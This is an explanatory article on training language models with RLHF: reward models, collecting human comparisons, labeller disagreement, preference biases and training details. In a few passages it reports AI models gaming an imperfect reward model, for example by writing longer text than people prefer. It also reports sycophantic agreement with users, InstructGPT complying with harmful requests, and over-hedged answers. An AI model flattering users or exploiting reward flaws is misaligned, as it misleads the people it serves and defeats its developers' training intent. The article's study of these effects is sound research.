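# Training a language model online against a reward model learned from human preferences

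## What the pipeline does and why it uses a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second neural network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

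Developers normally apply RLHF after two earlier stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model general knowledge and a command of language. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, gets it to follow instructions in roughly the right style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the usual reasons for adding RLHF. Good example answers are expensive to write, and there is rarely one correct answer when the goal is a quality such as tone or harmlessness. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

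### Policy, prompt, response and reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A rule that gives the probability of each action is a *policy*. In RLHF the language model is the policy and its actions are tokens. The text it starts from is the *prompt*, $x$, and the text it produces is the *response*, $y$. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens:

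$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The *reward*, $r(x,y)$, is in the basic setup a single number for the finished response. One prompt with its response makes an *episode*. Training aims to raise the average reward over prompts from some collection $D$ and responses from the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The pipeline uses a learned reward model because there is no built-in score for how helpful an answer is. In a video game, the program already computes a score that can serve as the reward.

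### Once round the loop

The developers start with a set of prompts and sample two or more responses to each, mostly from the SFT model. Hired labellers then mark the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on several language models, in which a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second, and that recorded choice is called a *comparison*.

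Next the developers fit the reward model. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of the token probabilities. Training adjusts it so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones, generally under the assumption that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose the higher-scoring response:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

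If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 4.2 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it to.

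From this point, training needs no human labels. The developers take a batch of prompts, sample fresh responses (*rollouts*) from the policy, and score each one with the reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which in the classic pipeline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the policy's weights so that tokens from responses that did better than expected become more probable and tokens from those that did worse become less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of thousands or millions of episodes. Throughout, the developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of its starting point. When the run ends, the developers can stop, or they can have people compare responses from the improved policy and repeat the process.

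### Where the method came from

The modern version begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. The basic idea was older, and they presented their contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using PPO with a KL penalty to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts, used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and supervised the labellers much more closely. People preferred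 the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to GPT-3, and called the result InstructGPT. They used supervised fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then PPO, the sequence that Liu and colleagues describe as standard.

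### Why people do not score the responses themselves

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored trials. Christiano and colleagues called it "prohibitively expensive" to use human feedback directly as the reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors instead compared clips of one to two seconds, taking 3 to 5 seconds per query on average. An experiment with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward covered the rest. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing, so reducing the number of labels further would save little.

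Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip, and there are still far fewer human judgements than training episodes. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices for their style tasks and 60,000 for summarisation, while each PPO run used 2 million episodes. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, and collecting their training set took thousands of labeller hours; one PPO run used 1 million episodes. If a labeller could score a summary in one minute, scoring a million for a single run would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Developers usually do more than one run. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against the same reward model with different strengths of KL penalty, and needed people only to judge the results.

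Waiting for human scores would be a problem even if the labour were free. The smaller of the two models processed 512 episodes per batch, which makes about 2,000 batches in a run, and each batch can't start until the previous one has been scored. If labellers worked day and night and scored each batch in an hour, the run would still spend about 80 days waiting.

The pipeline would not need a learned reward if a good automatic metric existed. The usual metric for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, or at chance, on pairs from models trained on human feedback. The reward model did better on such pairs. It can also score text that nobody has looked at, which is necessary because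 nearly every rollout is new.

The cleanest way to measure how much performance is lost by training on a learned reward is to choose a task whose true reward is known and show the reward model only simulated comparisons based on it. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a classifier of positive and negative reviews standing in for the human. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, training on the learned reward did nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 labels, though their results on Atari games were more mixed. The review experiment somewhat overstates how well the method works, since the simulated judge always picked the continuation with the higher true score. Human judges are much less consistent. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of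 four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

### What the policy is really trained on

One can describe the reward model as distilled human judgement, because training compresses a set of human choices into a network that outputs scores. In machine learning, "distillation" more often means training a small model to imitate a large one. In RLHF, the reward model instead learns from people's choices, and it need not be small. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs the same size as the policy.

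The policy trains on a prediction of what labellers would say, rather than on their actual judgments, and the prediction is sometimes wrong. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward model "isn't a perfect representation of our labeler preferences", because it has limited capacity and saw few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. They also tested it on summaries that people had improved with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Such a bias matters more in RLHF than in grading a fixed set of texts, because the policy changes in whatever direction raises the score and can learn to write longer text than labellers prefer. The KL penalty limits this effect but does not remove it.

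Scoring every response by hand would remove any mismatch between the labellers' preferences and the reward model's scores, but the labellers' choices could still differ from what the developers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this problem when their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The labellers liked the results, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check on accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

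### Two meanings of "online"

"Online" has two meanings in writing on RLHF. *Online sampling* means training on responses from the current policy. The PPO stage always does this, even if the reward model stays fixed and every human label is months old. *Online labelling* means that people, or a substitute for them, compare new responses from the current policy during the project, and the developers update the reward model or the policy on those comparisons.

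Much of the literature uses "online" only for methods that keep collecting preference labels as training proceeds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, gives "Online-RLHF" as another name for repeated rounds of annotation and retraining. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines an algorithm as online if it can query the source of preferences again during training. By that definition, a PPO run that samples a million new responses and scores them with a fixed reward model is offline.

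Both senses can appear in the same paper. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study with simulated human choices, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage of online methods in earlier work to sampling from the current policy. Their "offline RLHF" baseline also samples from the current policy as it trains, but they call it offline because all the comparisons come from the starting model.

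The table compares some of these runs. For contrast, its first row shows direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, here with a fixed dataset. The weekly updates are from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic.

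| Run | Online sampling | Online labelling | Usual or original name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of comparisons | No | No | Offline |
| Ziegler and colleagues, labels on the original model's text only | Yes | No | Offline data collection |
| Asghari and colleagues, baseline | Yes | No | Offline RLHF |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in large batches | Offline setting |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, roughly weekly | Iterated online RLHF |
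| Ziegler and colleagues, labels throughout training | Yes | Yes, with 19 retrainings of the reward model | Online data collection |

The runs in the second and third rows use online sampling without online labelling, so the policy keeps changing while the reward model gets no new data on human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that if the trained policy ends up very different from the model whose text people labelled, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

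## Collecting human comparisons

A team collecting comparisons has to decide where the prompts come from, which models answer them, how labellers record their choices, who the labellers are and what instructions they follow. Ouyang and colleagues described each of these decisions for InstructGPT, and later projects have made several of them differently.

### Prompts and responses

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. Such prompts resemble what people will ask the finished model, but they need cleaning. The team dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also split the data by customer, so no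 customer had prompts in both the training and test sets.

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first instruction prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had listed when they applied for access. About 6,600 of the 33,200 prompts in the reward model's training set came from labellers.

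The customers did not represent the general public either. OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and over 96% of the data was in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, instead draws on two public collections of chatbot conversations, with separate portions for science and engineering, for code, and for 13 languages other than English.

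A reward model built for a single project will have to score text from the model in training, which is a good reason to collect comparisons of that model's responses. The responses compared for InstructGPT came mostly from its supervised models, and some came from models already trained with PPO. A dataset for general release has no single model to match. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and took the two responses to each prompt from different ones, which gives more variety.

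The way a team generates responses also limits what it can learn from people's choices. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared two datasets whose annotators were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. For PRISM, researchers sampled responses from 21 models at a setting that makes unusual wordings more common. The paired responses differed in style and in whether the model engaged at all with a topic such as abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model produced four answers under a prompt asking for diverse values. These answers differed in substance, such as how much they discussed the environment. A team can check how its responses differ before paying for any labels.

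### Pairs, rankings, strength and ties

Annotators usually compare responses rather than rate each one, because they disagree less over comparisons than over ratings, according to earlier work that *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reviews. They still disagree a good deal, and some choices are hard to explain. In one example from that study, a person asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The annotator chose a response that mentioned mayonnaise and mustard and added that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". The other response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

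Ranking several responses at once reduces how much labellers have to read. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a labeller who read nine responses supplied 36 comparisons. Collecting the same comparisons as separate pairs would have meant reading 72 responses. However, pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence. A labeller who misjudges one response out of nine can get up to eight pairs wrong. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted until the team changed how it grouped the pairs in training.

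Many projects also ask how much better the preferred response is. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Stronger preferences may be more reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators judged some pairs a second time and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

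Strength ratings also depend on who collects them. In the NVIDIA dataset, annotators from the contractor Scale AI mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from a second contractor, Translated, more often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two groups had been trained differently, but the second group also had different and possibly easier prompts. A team that assumes "much better" means the same thing from every supplier could mistake differences between suppliers for differences between responses.

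Without a tie button, labellers who have no preference must invent one, and some labels will be close to coin flips. But the usual training method needs a winner and a loser, so a tie takes as much work to collect as any other judgement and then goes unused. Wang and colleagues offered no tie button, but averaging three ratings and rounding the result to a whole number still produced some ties. They published the tied samples but left them out of reward-model training. Annotators could also mark both responses as invalid, and a single such vote removed the sample.

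### Who labels

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- flagging sensitive text, which the researchers compared with their own flags;
- ranking model outputs, which they compared with their own rankings;
- writing responses to delicate prompts, which they marked from 1 to 7;
- naming the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

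The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and a writing score of 6 out of 7. The researchers made the final selection by judgement. The test therefore favoured people who already saw things much as the researchers did. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could train its members and answer their questions in a shared chat room. A large team has more kinds of people and more expertise but loses that close contact. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on the NVIDIA dataset. Those who judged scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web to check claims but could not consult a language model.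 Expertise matters more as models improve, since a layperson can't tell which of two plausible proofs is wrong.

### What the instructions say

InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. The priorities differed because training for harmlessness would have required the team to decide when the model should refuse, and they worried that it would start refusing innocent requests too.

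Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and one response complies while the other declines. If 80% of labellers choose compliance under the training instructions, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores compliance higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.4$ points. If only 20% of the same labellers would choose it under the evaluation instructions, the correct gap is $-1.4$, so the learned gap has the wrong sign. Collecting more labels under the training instructions only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise, and PPO then makes compliance more likely.

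On most prompts, the same response wins under both priorities. Labellers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, and an average over all prompts could easily hide a fault confined to a group that small. The finished model behaved as one would expect from the mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But they didn't train a version under the opposite priority, so part of this could come from the model being better at following instructions.

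Smaller points in the instructions can affect the model's behaviour in the same way. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to reward humility about what one can know, and the researchers suspected that this was partly why the model gave hedged answers to simple questions. One such question was what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and the model's answer was that nobody could predict the result accurately.

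### How far disagreement limits the reward model

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% (±1.5 points) of the time. A separate group, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not by itself lead to higher agreement.

These figures put a limit on how well any reward model can predict a single label. Assume that each labeller gives the majority view with the same probability $p$ on every pair, independently of the others, and that there are no ties. Two labellers agree when both give the majority view or both give the minority view:

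$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2}\approx 0.84$$

A perfect predictor of the majority view would then match an individual labeller's choice about 84% of the time. For the second group, the same calculation gives 87%.

The assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair is the weakest one, and it probably makes the ceiling look too high. At the opposite extreme, labellers are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Overall agreement of 72.6% would then require them to be unanimous on 45.2% of pairs. The perfect predictor would be right on all of those pairs and half of the others, so its accuracy would also be 72.6%. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same overall agreement falls between these two cases, so the ceiling is between 73% and 84%.

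This range makes InstructGPT's reward-model results hard to judge. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% on the others. A better model could improve on the first figure by more than 11 points if every pair were equally hard, but by almost nothing if the disagreement came only from pairs that split labellers evenly. Finding out which is true requires several labels per pair, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one because of cost.

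Collecting more labels per pair reduces the noise. With $p$ at 0.84 and the same assumptions, the majority vote of three labellers matches the wider majority about 93% of the time. This costs three times as much per pair, and the same money could instead pay for single labels on three times as many pairs.

The assumption that labellers make mistakes independently is also doubtful. Labellers who share a chat room and a set of instructions may make the same mistakes, which raises their agreement. A shared bias counts as part of the majority view in the calculation, so a reward model could reach the ceiling and still give worse answers higher scores.

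### Biases in what people choose

The direct way to look for a bias is to change one feature of a response and leave the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to make responses longer, more agreeable or heavier in jargon, and then to rewrite the results to reverse the change, for a fair comparison. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the more agreeable version about half the time. Only lists appealed to people about as much as they did to reward models.

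The longer versions in this test were padded, because the rewriting prompt asked for more words and no other change. In ordinary data, a longer answer often contains more information, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the common belief that labellers reward length. The human verdicts on length are also weak evidence, because the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three judges agreed on only about one length pair in six.

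*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, used a design closer to real conditions. The researchers took pairs of outputs of unequal quality, regenerated the weaker one to reverse which was longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 of these comparisons. They warned against calling any resulting length effect a bias, since good legal work may need the space for detail and unusual cases. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length and other simple features individually had only weak effects in HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

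A feature can also be more common in preferred responses even if people don't like it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a popular training collection. When only one of two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. People had mostly rejected jargon in the controlled test, so presumably it tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons. A reward model can't easily separate the effects of features that appear together. The collection combines human labels with labels from language models, so neither figure measures human taste alone.

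Movva and colleagues looked for such patterns without deciding in advance what to test. They trained a small network to find the main ways paired responses differ, had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how much each one changes a response's chance of winning with length held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of their results.

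| Feature of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts a definite opinion rather than staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |

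On this evidence, a confident tone helps in some settings and hurts in others. PRISM's annotators were discussing values and controversies, where a firm opinion from a chatbot can annoy people. The HH-RLHF result is also ambiguous, because it groups honest uncertainty with dodging the question. All of these results are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, but a reward model will learn a correlation whether or not it reflects a cause.

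Agreement with the user has had the most attention, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In existing preference data, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's views, and people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, using a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the size of the effect varied between datasets and was often largest where agreeing was the right thing to do. Together with the even split in the controlled test, these results make it unlikely that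 labellers reward flattery in general. The pressure towards agreement seems real but small, and it depends on the topic and on how the labels were collected.

### Feedback from users of a product

Companies can also collect judgements from their own users, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Apart from cost, the main advantage is that users know what they meant. A paid labeller has to guess the intention from the prompt, and InstructGPT's labellers usually didn't know the context in which a customer had written it. But a thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it isn't a comparison and doesn't fit directly into the training method described earlier. Only some users click, and nobody has screened or instructed them.

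Arenas come closer to paid comparison. On these websites, such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena was against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, while HH-RLHF's paid annotators preferred responses that refused unethical requests. Many teams mix the two datasets and so train their reward models on contradictory preferences. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

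*compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena that the French government runs to gather preferences in French, lists other possible distortions. Voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and they may mark down a model for responding slowly. The paper presents these as cautions, not as measured effects. Paid labelling avoids the problem of response speed as long as the labellers see finished text.

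### Open preference datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as its 2024 predecessor. Three to five people judged each sample and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that were closest together, and discarded the sample if even those differed by more than two steps. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89 by a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. This figure is not comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, because the filter had already removed the ratings and samples on which people disagreed most. The filter removes careless work, but also questions on which careful people differ, so a reward model can learn little about those questions from this dataset.

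*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People can't check that many, so the curation has two stages. Human supervision first establishes quality, and language models then judge the remaining pairs under human guidance. Wang and colleagues had argued against leaving labels to a language model. They noted that GPT-4, which had labelled some earlier datasets, scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and tended to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Human guidance is meant to limit such errors, and early results support the mixed approach. The Skywork team's 1.7-billion-parameter reward model scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one, and its 8-billion-parameter model came first among open reward models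 on all seven. The developers ran these tests themselves, using prepared sets of responses, which are easier to score than the output of a policy in training.

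## Training the reward model

After collecting the comparisons, the developers train a network to predict them. The standard method dates to 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests.

### From choices to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a positive strength. A competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. Here the competitors are responses, and the strength of a response is $e$ raised to the power of its score:

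$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form. The score difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a person picks $A$. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

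Training looks for the network weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the $N$ choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimising a loss:

$$L(\phi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

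Suppose the reward model gives response $A$ a score of 1.5 and response $B$ a score of 0.5. It predicts that a person will choose $A$ with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$. If the person chooses $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.731=0.313$. If the person chooses $B$, the loss is $-\ln 0.269=1.313$. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of $\ln 2=0.693$ on every comparison, so a useful one must have a lower average loss.

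Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. In the example, it is 0.269 if the person chooses $A$ and 0.731 if the person chooses $B$. When the scores differ by 5 points, the push is less than 0.01 if the choice matches the model's prediction and more than 0.99 if it contradicts it. Late in training, most of the change therefore comes from close pairs and from pairs where the model's prediction contradicts the label, including those the labeller got wrong.

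### Scores have no natural zero

Since only the gap between scores affects the prediction, adding 10 to both scores in the example changes nothing. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes this point for any shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

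Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so no amount of data can determine the per-prompt offset $c(x)$. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a bug fix that scores 1. A team that keeps only the responses in a dataset that score above a fixed threshold will partly be selecting prompts with high offsets rather than good responses.

In reinforcement learning, the shift does not change which policy is best, because it changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the policy does. But it makes rewards vary more from prompt to prompt, which adds noise to training unless the algorithm subtracts a suitable baseline. The shift also matters if the developers add a fixed reward or penalty, because how severe a 1-point deduction is depends on where zero is set.

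The scale of the scores does affect the predictions. Doubling every score would change the prediction in the example from 73% to 88%. The labels therefore determine how large the gaps between scores should be, and developers set the strength of the KL penalty relative to those gaps.

### A language model with one output

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state. The list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. In a reward model, the new final layer that turns this list into a score is a single row of weights $w$, one for each entry, and a constant $b$:

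$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)+b$$

If the developers trained only $w$, this would be logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. They usually train the whole network, so the hidden states also change to suit the task.

The early papers left many practical details in their code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, openly reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details that can affect the result. They chose summarisation because summaries are short and easier to evaluate than general answers. They used models from the Pythia family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and included the failed runs in their analysis. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, throughout, whereas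 OpenAI had searched for the best one at every stage.

The study used OpenAI's data, with 116,722 posts and reference summaries for supervised fine-tuning and 92,858 comparisons for the reward model. GPT-3.5 rather than people judged the final summaries, so the study is better evidence about how to make the pipeline work than about how much people like its output.

The reward model produces a number at every token, but developers use only the one at the end-of-text token, which marks the end of the response, as the score. The hidden state at a token depends on that token and those before it, so only the last one depends on the whole response. In one summary that ended with "leave me alone?", Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model produced −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Earlier values were as low as −7. Only the 0.65 is a valid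 score, because the training loss applies only at the end-of-text token.

It is easy to read the reward from the wrong position. Responses in a batch differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back by one to reach the end marker. If the same token served as both padding and end marker, a common shortcut that they advise against, the code would read the reward at the last word instead.

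### Starting weights, epochs and centring

The table compares the reward-model settings in the reproduction with those of InstructGPT.

| Setting | Huang and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion | 6 billion |
| Starting weights | Supervised model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets |
| Data | 92,858 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,200 prompts |
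| Epochs | 1 | 1 |
| Batch | 64 comparisons | 64 prompts, with up to 2,304 comparisons |
| Peak learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $9\times10^{-6}$ |
| Texts with an average score of 0 | Reference summaries | Labellers' example answers |

A reward model initialized from the supervised model starts with a network that already handles the task, and only the new output row has random weights. Ouyang and colleagues used a different version of GPT-3, mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model.

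The choice among model families seems to matter more. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared 40 starting models and found that replacing the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, with the best model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. The best model on a benchmark may still be wrong for a given project. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained policy could be significantly worse if the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

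Both recipes train for a single epoch, or pass over the data. Changing InstructGPT's learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly worsened predictions on new comparisons. One reason is that the loss on a comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, and never reaches zero. A network that can memorise its training pairs can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening gaps that are already in the right direction, which makes it overconfident. Malik and colleagues found that, contrary to accepted practice, training for more than one epoch can help. A team can choose the number of epochs for its own data by checking the loss on held-out comparisons after each pass.

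The last step is centring. Huang and colleagues scored the reference summaries with the finished reward model and set the constant $b$ so that the average score became 0. Without this step, the general level of the scores varies arbitrarily between training runs. Across the four seeds of their 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, although accuracy hardly changed. After centring, a positive score means that a response is better than a typical reference, but only roughly, because one constant can't remove a shift $c(x)$ that differs for every prompt.

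### Training on rankings

Each InstructGPT ranking covered $K=4$ to $9$ responses, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. At first the team shuffled the comparisons as independent examples, and the reward model overfitted within a single epoch.

The cause was repetition. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it could contribute to eight separate weight updates in one pass over the data. The team fixed this by treating all the comparisons for a prompt as one element of a batch, with the loss

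$$L_x(\phi)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking. All the comparisons involving a response now affect the weights in the same update. Dividing by the number of pairs gives each prompt equal weight, so a ranking of nine does not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

The change also reduced computation, because the network scores each response once and reuses the score in every comparison. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the reward model did much better on held-out comparisons after the change.

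### Why InstructGPT's reward model was small

OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. The instability mattered because OpenAI also used the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come.

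The other reason for using a 6-billion-parameter reward model was to save compute. During PPO, the largest policy and its frozen reference copy together have 350 billion parameters. Adding a reward model and value function of 6 billion each brings the total to 362 billion, compared with 700 billion if each had 175 billion. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably over a wide range of learning rates and produced policies as strong as those trained with larger reward models.

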